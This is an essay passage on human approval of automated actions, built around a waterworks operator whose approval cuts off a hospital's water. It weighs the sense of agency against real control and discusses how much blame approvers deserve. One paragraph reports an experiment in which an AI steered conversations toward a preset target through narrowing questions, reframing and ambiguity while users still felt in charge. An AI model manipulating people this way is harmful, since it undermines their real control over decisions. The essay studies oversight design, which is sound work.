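The display may also have helped people tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones. Participants rated how far they agreed with each imposed choice. On hard trials, their agreement rose with each step in reliability when they could see the system's confidence. When they couldn't, agreement differed significantly only between the least and most reliable systems. An approver who could refuse might use that knowledge when deciding.

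The effect will probably be smaller in a real control room, for two reasons. In the experiment, the displayed confidence matched each system's actual reliability and the difficulty of the trial, whereas real software may show high confidence when it is wrong. Participants also learned after every trial whether the choice had been correct, while the waterworks operator may hear only about the worst mistakes.

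The display is still worth copying in one respect, which is that it gave a figure for the option the system did not select as well as for the one it did. An operator who reads that the software rates valve 12 at 55 and valve 14 at 45 has a reason to look at valve 14. Pagliari and colleagues think that seeing the alternatives can help people challenge a decision, but they add that nobody has tested how many alternatives people can take in before the benefit disappears.

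### Explaining what the system is trying to achieve

A system can also explain the reasons for an action it proposes. Pagliari and colleagues borrow the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction between proximal intentions, about what to do in the present situation, and distal intentions, about longer-term goals. The waterworks software might state that its proximal intention is to stop the surge in one main and its distal intention is to keep pressure steady across the district until morning. People who act together feel more agency when they share their intentions, so the hope is that disclosing a machine's intentions will have the same effect.

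*Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) tested this in simulated autonomous driving. Participants either controlled the car or had an AI system assist them, and they saw a proximal explanation, a distal one, both or neither. They reported feeling less in control with the AI. Explanations restored some of that feeling, and both kinds together restored the most. This is better evidence than the confidence experiments, because automation did lower people's ratings and the explanations raised them.

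In an earlier poster, *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (2023), Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues also found the strongest sense of agency when a self-driving system explained both aims, but they used an indirect measure. The two designs are so alike that they may not be independent tests. Much of the other research on these remedies also comes from overlapping teams, so replications by other groups would help. Bruno Berberian co-authored both the work on advance notice and the 2023 confidence study, and Valérian Chambon co-authored the confidence study and the driving poster.

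Explanations can also make approvers less critical. *The Transparency Paradox* cites a 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct, and a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations increased overreliance. The waterworks software could explain both of its aims perfectly without mentioning the hospital. An operator who understood the plan might feel more involved in it but be no more likely to spot the mistake.

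Pagliari and colleagues warn that the line between explanation and manipulation can be thin. They want explanations to help people understand what an algorithm is meant to achieve and how, not merely to look convincing. Explanations for approvers should include reasons the proposal might be wrong.

### Asking approvers to reflect or commit first

Didion and colleagues instead suggest adding "friction", deliberate obstacles that slow people down and prompt them to think about their responsibility. In the game, people's judgements of agency differed from their immediate feelings, so the researchers conclude that designers can't rely on those feelings.

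The researchers did not test any prompts, so this is an inference from their results, and their data give a reason to doubt it. When asked whether they had caused the movement, participants mostly said no unless they had specified its direction. An approver who stops to reflect may likewise conclude, correctly, that the software chose the valve. An approval step that lets operators specify something therefore looks more promising than one that only asks them to think.

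A commit-first prompt can strengthen the sense of agency. The waterworks operator would see the pressure readings and pick a valve before seeing the software's proposal. If the proposal matched, the operator would be carrying out a choice they had already made, and if it didn't, they would know there was something to investigate. Committing first also produces an opinion the software hasn't influenced, which mock jurors may have valued in the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

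The claim that commit-first prompts strengthen felt agency still rests mainly on argument. The closest test is in one part of *Aligning Minds and Machines*, where participants declared their intentions. Explanations did less to restore their sense of agency when the outcome differed from what they had declared, probably because people who have said what they want are more aware of not getting it. This suggests that asking operators for their choice and then overriding it could backfire, so a commit-first prompt should let them keep their choice when it differs from the automated proposal. A proper test would compare operators who commit first with operators who see the proposal straight away, and measure felt agency separately for cases where the operator agrees with the proposal and cases where they disagree.

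### Feeling in control without having control

Magicians have long known how to give people a sense of choice while deciding the result themselves. They call this "forcing". Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, uses it to argue that feeling like the author of a choice is compatible with somebody else having steered it. The paper is theoretical, but it draws on experiments by Alice Pailhès, Gustav Kuhn and others, and it sorts the tricks by what the magician interferes with:

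- The magician can influence the choice itself. In the "position force", one card lies where it is easiest to reach, so people are more likely to take it, although they could take another.
- The magician can break the link between the choice and its result. In the "criss-cross force", a spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the cut doesn't determine which card the magician reveals. Many people fail to notice and feel that they controlled the outcome.
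- The magician can decide afterwards what the choice meant. If a spectator points to the wrong object, the magician treats it as the one to discard.

Approval screens could do the same, even unintentionally. A large green "engage" button beside a small grey "reject" link resembles the position force. A button resembles the criss-cross force if the valve closes whether or not the operator presses it. Recording an operator's silence as consent assigns a meaning to that behaviour after the fact.

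AI systems can use these techniques too. Toida cites a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues (not the earlier one with the moving dot) in which an AI used narrowing questions, reframing and deliberate ambiguity to steer a conversation towards a preset target. Participants still reported fairly high agency. Toida concludes that a strong feeling of authorship is not evidence that an influence is legitimate, and may even mean that people have failed to recognise the influence.

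This kind of steering works best when people don't notice it, but people can see the proposal on an approval screen. The danger is therefore greatest in designs that add choices to make approvers feel more involved. In the drone study, having two options was enough to preserve participants' feeling of responsibility, although neither option could have prevented the final crash. Faas and colleagues' warning about "pseudo-choices" applies to any menu whose options all lead to the same harm.

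#### The case for useful illusions

Some researchers think an illusion of control can be worth having. Ueda and colleagues suggest keeping operators continuously involved in running equipment while automation improves their performance, even if the equipment doesn't fully follow their actions. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that inducing such illusions raises ethical questions, but they would weigh these against the benefit of keeping operators engaged and ready to take over. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute limits the idea to low-stakes settings, such as training, where a system can't act on everything a user asks for.

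That restriction seems right for approvals. A trainee in a simulator loses little by wrongly believing that a button works. In a working control room, the approver is there to stop bad proposals. If "reject" does nothing, nobody can stop them, and an illusion of control would hide this from the operator and perhaps from the managers. The illusion may not keep the operator engaged for long either, since someone who discovers that the button does nothing has little reason to keep reading the proposals.

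Designers can, however, increase both felt and actual control. A "reject" button that works, a list of the buildings a valve supplies, or a way to change how long it stays shut would give operators more power over the outcome and probably also a stronger sense of agency. A study by Tanimoto and colleagues (2017), which Pagliari and colleagues describe, suggests that people can keep real influence while a machine helps them. When a semi-automatic system blended the operator's own path with an ideal one, people performed better and felt about as much agency as under manual control. They felt much less agency when the system took over reaching the goal.

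### A test for real control

Two questions help to separate an approval step that adds control from one that only adds the feeling of it. Would a different decision by the approver have changed the outcome? And could the approver have known to make it, with the information and time available? The answers for the waterworks depend on the screen:

| Screen | Would a different decision have kept the hospital's water on? | Could the operator have known to make it? |
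|---|---|---|
| "Engage" button, but the valve closes after ten seconds anyway | No | No such decision existed |
| Menu of three valves that all supply the hospital, with no way to refuse | No | No such decision existed |
| "Engage" and "reject", with only the valve's number | Yes | No |
| "Engage" and "reject", with a list of the buildings affected | Yes | Yes, given time to read it |

The second screen shows why felt agency is a poor guide. It offers the most options, so operators might well feel more in control with it than with the fourth, but only the fourth gives them a realistic chance to protect the hospital.

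The test is close to the idea of "meaningful human control". The philosopher Scott Robbins, whom Pagliari and colleagues cite, argues that such control should enable people to accept, ignore, challenge or override an algorithm's decision. An override button satisfies only the first half of the test, because people also need a way to find out when to press it.

Even if the answer to both questions is "yes", the operator may be able to change the outcome but not make it a good one. For example, refusing might keep the hospital's water on but let the surge burst a main. The test also doesn't detect gentler kinds of steering. Someone who falls for the position force could have taken a different card, and an operator faced with a huge "engage" button can still click the small "reject" link. Designers could check for this steering by showing the same proposals in a neutral layout and seeing whether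 people decide differently.

They could also measure whether a new screen adds control by mixing harmful test proposals with harmless ones. Suppose operators using the old screen refuse 20 of 100 harmful proposals and 5 of 100 harmless ones. If a new screen raises their ratings of control but leaves both numbers unchanged, it has changed only how they feel. If they refuse 60 harmful proposals and still 5 harmless ones, they have gained real control. If they refuse 60 harmful proposals and 45 harmless ones, most of the change is probably a general reluctance to approve, and the utility will have to deal with many needless refusals. None of the experiments on notice, confidence or explanations discussed above measured this in people who could refuse a machine's proposal.

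### When there are hundreds of approvals

Any remedy that slows each approval takes a lot of time when approvals are frequent. An operator who handles 300 proposals a day and spends an extra 20 seconds on each loses 100 minutes. If the extra step applied only to the 15 proposals that could have hard-to-undo effects, such as cutting off a hospital, it would take five minutes.

Reflection prompts take time, and people also get used to them. If fatigue is why people in Anthropic's test blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, a reflection prompt on every request could add to that fatigue, and people would soon dismiss the prompt as automatically as they approve the command. Long explanations have a similar problem. *The Transparency Paradox* cites a 2025 study by Ngo and colleagues in which too much transparency overloaded people and made them less willing to adopt a system.

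The remedies differ in how much effort they require. A list of affected buildings takes a few seconds to read and makes a check much more likely to reveal a mistake. A commit-first prompt requires the operator to work out an answer from scratch, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. It makes sense for rare, serious decisions, and perhaps for an occasional routine one so that operators stay able to decide for themselves.

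Designers then need a rule for choosing which proposals get the slower treatment. They could base it on what an action could damage and whether anyone could reverse it in time. At the waterworks, that might mean an automatic "engage" for a valve that serves an empty car park and a commit-first prompt for any valve on the hospital's line. Such a rule depends less on the judgement that the operator is there to check than one based on the software's confidence does. A confidence-based rule would skip the slower treatment whenever the software was confident but wrong.

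## Does a weaker sense of agency make approvers less blameworthy?

A weaker sense of agency probably doesn't make approvers less blameworthy by itself. Approvers deserve less blame when they couldn't have prevented the harm or couldn't reasonably have known about it, but someone can feel little agency even when they could have done both. A weak sense of agency might still reduce blame indirectly if it made checking harder for a person who never agreed to that risk. Other people's ratings of blame can't settle how much blame approvers deserve.

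### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for something only if they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that they had the right kind of power over what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, one common but partial account of this power is that the person could have acted differently. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or perhaps only that they could have known, what they were doing and what was wrong with it. Someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it.

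A waterworks operator meets both conditions if they have a working "reject" button, a list of the buildings affected and time to read it. An operator who can refuse but sees only a valve number may also meet them if a quick search would have shown what the valve supplies.

Philosophers dispute how much control a person needs to be responsible for an action. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to do something, and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones seems likely to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the story either leaves Jones some alternative or assumes that earlier events determined his choice, which they think would rule out responsibility.

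The waterworks screen raises a similar problem, because the valve closes after ten seconds anyway. An operator who presses "engage" after four seconds does close the valve, although the hospital would have lost its water in any case. If Frankfurt is right, "it would have happened anyway" may not be a complete excuse. The operator is at least answerable for deciding to press, which the timer didn't force.

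The dispute about knowledge matters more for careless approvers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether blameworthy people must be aware that their conduct is wrong overall, must believe it has the features that make it wrong, or need only be capable of noticing those features. An operator who never opened the list of buildings was capable of noticing the hospital but wasn't aware of it. If blame requires awareness, this operator is blameworthy only for knowingly skipping the check, and not at all if it never occurred to them to check.

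The usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, do not include how the action felt. Anyone who thinks a weak sense of agency excuses approvers therefore has to connect the feeling to control or knowledge, or argue that these conditions are incomplete.

### Is the feeling evidence of lost control?

After the hospital loses its water, the operator might tell investigators, "I never felt that I was the one closing the valve." This could be a sign that something was wrong with the controls. If the investigators then find that the "reject" button did not work, the operator has an excuse. That excuse depends on the broken button rather than the feeling, so a colleague with the same screen who had felt fully in control would have it too.

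The feeling is also poor evidence of how much control a person has. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, report that people tend to feel less agency when they see an AI system as having more agency, even if their objective control stays the same. In Chen and Zhang's balloon task, people felt less in control when the computer picked their key, although they could still stop the balloon whenever they liked.

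A weak sense of agency may be poor evidence that an operator lacked control. In an invented example, operators had no real control in 20 of 100 harmful approvals, and they felt little agency in 18 of those 20. They also felt little agency in 48 of the 80 approvals they did control. An operator who reports a weak sense of agency then has an 18 in 66 chance, or 27%, of having lacked control, compared with 20% before the report. Investigators would learn far more by testing the button.

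A weak sense of agency can also matter if it leads operators to believe that they can't refuse. Someone who reasonably thinks that "reject" does nothing, perhaps because it failed last week, has control without knowing it. Their mistake may excuse them under the knowledge condition. This excuse doesn't apply to an operator who knows that the button works but hardly feels that the approval was their own action.

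### Is the feeling part of being responsible?

A more ambitious argument is that people aren't fully responsible for an action unless they see themselves in a certain way. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended a version of this in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a responsible action must come from a process that responds to reasons, such as deliberation, and that the process must be the person's own. People make it their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which has three parts:

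- They see themselves as the source of their behaviour, so that their choices make a difference in the world.
- They accept that other people may fairly praise or blame them for how they use this power.
- They hold both of these beliefs because of appropriate evidence.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people take responsibility for a kind of process, usually while growing up, and not for each action separately. An operator who weighs a proposal to close a valve and presses "engage" is using a process that became their own long ago. So on this account, they aren't excused just because they don't feel like the source of the valve's closing.

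Someone defending the operator could reply that approving a machine's choice is a different kind of process, in which software does much of the reasoning. The strength of this reply depends on how finely we divide processes into kinds, and there is no obvious right way to do that. Even if approving is a separate kind, an operator who takes a job checking the software's proposals seems to have taken responsibility for that process.

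Galen Strawson explored the related idea in *Freedom and Belief* (1986) that if freedom were possible, people would have to believe they were free agents in order to be free. *Freedom and Commitment* (2026) calls theories of this type "Subjectivist" and compares being free to being fashionable. Suppose a visitor to Paris comes from a remote community with its own customs, and her everyday outfit happens to match the latest style. She still isn't fashionable, because being fashionable depends partly on how she sees what she is wearing.

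Strawson's view doesn't give approvers a special excuse either. The relevant belief is a general one about being a free agent, and a person can hold it while feeling little control over a particular valve. Strawson also argues that nobody is truly morally responsible, because that would require people to be responsible for having become who they are. If he is right, operators are free of blame whether or not they feel in control.

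#### Disowning an action

If people deserved blame only for actions that felt like their own, they could escape blame by disowning what they do. Imagine two operators who approve the same harmful proposal without reading it. One feels responsible for the result, while the other has got into the habit of thinking "the software did it" and feels no responsibility. It would be strange if that habit made the second operator less blameworthy.

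A defender of the requirement could say that the second operator deserves blame for developing the habit. This reply works if the operator chose to think this way, but some people may always have felt detached from the harm they do. Their detachment seems to make them more worrying without making them less blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza's demand for evidence doesn't solve the problem, because someone who refuses to see themselves as a source of harm, despite the evidence, still hasn't taken responsibility in their sense.

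#### Negligence

We also blame people for things they had no sense of doing. In *Who Knew?* (2009), the philosopher George Sher describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she picks up her children from school. She expects to be quick, but a dispute at the school takes hours and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She never decided to leave it there that long and had no sense of doing so. Sher thinks she is still blameworthy, because she missed something that a person in her position should have noticed, and the lapse came from her own attitudes and habits.

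An operator who misses the hospital on a list of buildings is in much the same position. If Sher is right, the operator can deserve blame without feeling that they cut off a hospital. Philosophers who think blame requires awareness would object that the operator didn't know about the hospital, but that objection doesn't depend on how much agency the operator felt.

#### What scientists and legal scholars conclude

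Some researchers connect the sense of agency to responsibility in ways that might seem to excuse approvers who feel less agency. Haggard's *Sense of agency in the human brain* (2017) describes this sense as underpinning the concept of responsibility in human societies. *The Experience of Agency* (2009), by Haggard and Tsakiris, also discusses what psychological research on the sense of agency implies for responsibility.

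In *Action, agency and responsibility*, Frith (2013) thinks people feel responsible because they experience themselves as causes and believe they could have acted differently. He argues that this feeling holds societies together because it lets people hold each other to account for deliberate antisocial acts.

These claims explain where the idea of responsibility comes from and what it does for a society. Hunger may similarly explain why people care about food, but food also nourishes people who aren't hungry. So the claims don't imply that a person must feel a sense of agency each time they deserve blame.

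Frith also gives a reason not to let the feeling of agency decide who is to blame, since people know surprisingly little about their own actions. In one experiment he describes, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On a few trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected, and participants usually justified a choice they hadn't made.

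A crime usually involves both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Bigenwald and Chambon (2019), in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, come closest to making the feeling of agency a legal requirement. They argue that criminal responsibility depends on the accused person's experience of agency and on how society assesses that experience. To be responsible, in their view, the accused needs only to have had the impression that they could avoid doing wrong.

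Even this view does little to excuse approvers. Bigenwald and Chambon require only some sense or report of authorship, and an operator who deliberately presses "engage" to close a valve will normally have it. They also explain that courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. Leaving a toddler to play beside a staircase, for example, can be criminal negligence because any reasonable person would foresee the danger. Careless approvers are more likely to be accused of negligence than of intentional harm, and their feelings would matter least in negligence cases, even though that is where they would most want to rely on them.

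Haggard writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that legal systems often assume people experience agency over the outcomes they predict. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary actions, but if it is false for a particular person, that doesn't necessarily mean the law should acquit them.

### Would a weak sense of agency reduce praise too?

If felt agency is part of responsibility, its absence should reduce praise for good actions as well as blame for bad ones. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) provide a test case in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. They compared Belgian military officer cadets with civilians who had done the same task earlier. Each participant did two rounds of the task in a brain scanner. In each round, an experimenter gave 120 orders, 80 of them to give another person an electric shock. Participants earned five cents for each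 shock, though the cadets had to give the money to charity. The researchers told participants they didn't have to obey.

Cadets refused less often than civilians, but every cadet refused at least once. In one round, a tone followed each keypress after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and participants estimated the delay. Across both groups, the estimates were on average 52 ms too short when participants obeyed and 5 ms too short when they disobeyed. Tricoche and colleagues interpret the smaller underestimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency during disobedience, especially among cadets.

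The evidence for this is weak, even setting aside the general doubts about time estimates. Cadets differed from civilians on only one of the two scores calculated from the estimates, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The Bayes factors were inconclusive or favoured no effect. Cadets who refused more often tended to give shorter estimates, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency, and to report feeling more responsible.

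But suppose the finding is right, and a cadet who refuses to hurt someone hardly feels that the refusal is their own. This cadet doesn't seem to deserve less praise than one who refuses with a strong sense of agency. Many people would think the cadet deserves more, because disobeying went against years of training. If a weak sense of agency doesn't reduce praise here, we need a reason to think it reduces blame when an approver does harm.

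The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers doubt that praise and blame require the same capacities. Difficulty may be a good reason to treat the two differently. When the right action is hard, people deserve more praise for doing it and less blame for failing. If a weak sense of agency makes an action harder, it could therefore increase the praise a cadet deserves and reduce the blame an approver deserves. The cadets are a problem for the claim that feeling in control is part of responsibility, but not for the claim that losing that feeling makes it harder to act well.

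### When a weak sense of agency makes care harder

A nurse who misreads a label at the end of a double shift deserves less blame than a rested nurse who makes the same mistake, because reading it correctly would have taken more effort. If confirming automated actions similarly drains an operator's attention, the operator deserves less blame for missing the hospital. This is the most plausible way for a weak sense of agency to reduce blame, but it depends on a weaker sense of agency making approvers less careful, and no experiment has shown that it does.

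Even if it does, an operator may have been able to foresee the problem. Bigenwald and Chambon point out that the law doesn't excuse people who got drunk voluntarily, because it assumes they knew what alcohol would do. It can excuse involuntary intoxication, such as the side effects of a medicine. They also note that a kleptomaniac who knows about the condition could warn the shop owner. An operator who notices that approvals are becoming automatic could ask for a break, pass the next proposal to a colleague or report the problem. Doing none of these might be more blameworthy than missing the hospital.

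The operator also accepted the job. A utility employs approvers to check the software's proposals, and the hospital relies on those checks. If the tedium of checking fully excused approvers, their role would give the hospital very little protection.

This reply works only if the operator accepted the role freely and knew what it involved. Someone who would lose their income by refusing the role, or whose manager punishes requests for a slower pace, has not accepted its risks very freely. Consent can also go out of date, since an operator who agreed to handle 30 proposals a day hasn't agreed to handle 300.

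Operators can be well informed without having heard of the sense of agency, as long as they know that their attention drifts. Similarly, drinkers can know that wine slows their reactions without knowing how it affects the brain. But a new operator might sincerely expect to read the five-hundredth proposal as carefully as the first. If the utility has seen attention decline in other operators and doesn't tell the new one, that operator's acceptance counts for less.

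Approvers also need to understand the system well enough to do the job. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, discusses a "tracing" condition proposed by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires that somebody involved understands both what the system does and their own responsibility for it. Tiebosch imagines Mark, who has no medical training and tells a diagnostic system to assess a patient. The diagnosis is wrong and the treatment makes the patient worse. The law could hold Mark responsible as a matter of policy, but it is harder to say that he is morally responsible for a decision he couldn't understand, even if his contract calls him the approver.

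If operators didn't accept the risk freely and knowingly, the difficulty of staying careful should reduce their blame but usually not remove it. Tired people can still read a short list, and the word "hospital" on that list is a strong reason to stop.

### Does the designer's blame reduce the approver's?

The designers of an approval step may have made it needlessly hard to use well. Limerick and colleagues give the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of the effects of poor design. The operators had come to trust a control panel, and conflicting information from it contributed to their initial inaction and delayed the response. The designers of such a panel may share the blame, but that doesn't necessarily make the operators less blameworthy.

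Sharing blame with others doesn't necessarily make an approver less blameworthy, because an accident doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame to divide. If one person pays another to burn down a house, the arsonist's blame isn't cut in half because the person who paid is also to blame. The total is greater than if the arsonist had thought of it and acted alone. Courts do sometimes divide fault into percentages, but partly because the victim needs compensation only once.

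Design can still reduce an approver's blame by changing what the approver could do or know. Suppose the waterworks software has a list of affected buildings, but the designer leaves it off the screen to save space. The operator who approves the closure has a good excuse, which the designer may lack. Now suppose the list is on the screen and the designer has only made the "engage" button large and green. The designer may deserve blame for encouraging hasty approvals, but that doesn't reduce the operator's blame, because the operator could still have read the list.

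A design that weakened the sense of agency and changed nothing else would be more like the large green button. It might reduce the operator's blame a little if it made checking harder, but only for the same reasons fatigue would. The reduction would be the same if the difficulty were part of the work rather than the result of bad design. Sometimes nobody is to blame, because the designer couldn't have foreseen the harm and the operator couldn't have known about it.

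Some philosophers think that blame is justified mainly by its effects. In 1930, Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives we should try to influence. On this view, designers are often better targets than approvers, since changing one screen can improve thousands of approvals. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is about the particular person who did wrong, whereas a concern with good results could lead us to target anyone our reaction might influence. In unusual cases, it could even justify treating people as blameworthy when we know they are innocent. Schlick's approach is useful for deciding whom to put under pressure after an accident, but not for deciding how much blame the operator deserves.

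### Four approvers

Imagine four operators who each approve a valve closure that leaves the hospital without water. Each had a list of the affected buildings that they could have understood and had time to read, but none of them read it. Two had a working "reject" button. The other two had buttons that did nothing, because the software closed the valve at a set time whatever they pressed. In each pair, one operator felt in control and the other felt hardly any control.

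The table gives four verdicts on whether each operator is to blame for the hospital losing its water. The verdicts in the last column are based on the assumption that blame is a fixed amount and that the designer's share is subtracted from the operator's.

| Operator | If the feeling is only evidence of control | If the feeling is part of responsibility | If losing the feeling makes care harder | If the designer takes a share of the blame |
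|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" works, feels in control | To blame | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| "Reject" works, feels little control | To blame | Not to blame | Less to blame, unless they freely and knowingly accepted the risk | Less to blame |
| Buttons do nothing, feels in control | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Buttons do nothing, feels little control | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

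The verdicts differ only for the operator who had a working "reject" button but felt little control. This operator knew how to refuse and could easily have found the reason to do so. The objections about disowned actions, negligence and praise all weigh against excusing them completely. They may deserve somewhat less blame if the work made checking harder and nobody had warned them, but not because they felt detached or because the designer is also at fault.

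The operator with dead buttons who felt in control isn't to blame for the hospital's loss of water, since nothing they could have pressed would have prevented it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is consistent with this, because it requires actual control as well as the right view of oneself. But by Bigenwald and Chambon's standard, the operator's state of mind could be as guilty as that of someone whose buttons worked, because they had the impression that they could avoid the harm, even though no act of theirs caused it.

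An operator who presses a dead button can still deserve blame for carelessness. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that we react largely to the goodwill, indifference or ill will that people show towards others. Someone who believes that pressing a button will close a valve, and doesn't check who depends on it, shows indifference even if the button does nothing.

The operator whose buttons did nothing was right to feel little control. If they had only a vague sense of this, they deserve little blame. But if they had worked out that the buttons did nothing, they should have told somebody, because the utility and the hospital both believed that a person was checking the software.

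### Does expecting blame keep people feeling responsible?

Blame may also affect how responsible approvers feel. Frith reports that the Greek philosopher Epicurus thought we come to see ourselves as causes by noticing that people, including ourselves, are praised and blamed for what they do. This fits how slowly children develop a sense of being responsible for their actions. They can tell a deliberate leg movement from a knee-jerk reflex by about the age of five, but they don't seem to feel true regret until about nine.

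Frith also describes experiments in which a few words changed how adults responded to their own actions. People who read that science has shown free will to be an illusion slowed down less after mistakes, a sign that they were adjusting their behaviour less. In another experiment, participants whose key presses were involuntary showed more binding when the researchers encouraged them to think of themselves as the cause of the tone. If a few words can do this in a single session, years of hearing "you will answer for what you approve" could plausibly affect an operator.

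Excusing people because they feel little responsibility could then make the problem worse. If a utility stopped blaming operators because they didn't feel that their approvals were their own actions, new operators would learn that approvals weren't really theirs, and might feel even less responsible than the old ones. This is speculative, since none of these experiments involved people who approve automated actions. Skitka and colleagues found that accountability can reduce automation bias, but that is an effect on behaviour, not on how responsible people felt.

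Blame also isn't deserved just because it might have benefits. Blaming operators whose "reject" button does nothing might make them feel more responsible, but it would be unfair, and they still couldn't protect the hospital.

Other things besides blame can make people think about their choices in advance. In an auction study that Frith cites, people bid more when they expected to learn the winning bid if they lost, apparently to avoid finding out that they had narrowly lost. Waterworks operators seldom learn what would have happened if they had refused a proposal. A utility could tell them after each serious closure, including those that went well, without blaming anyone.
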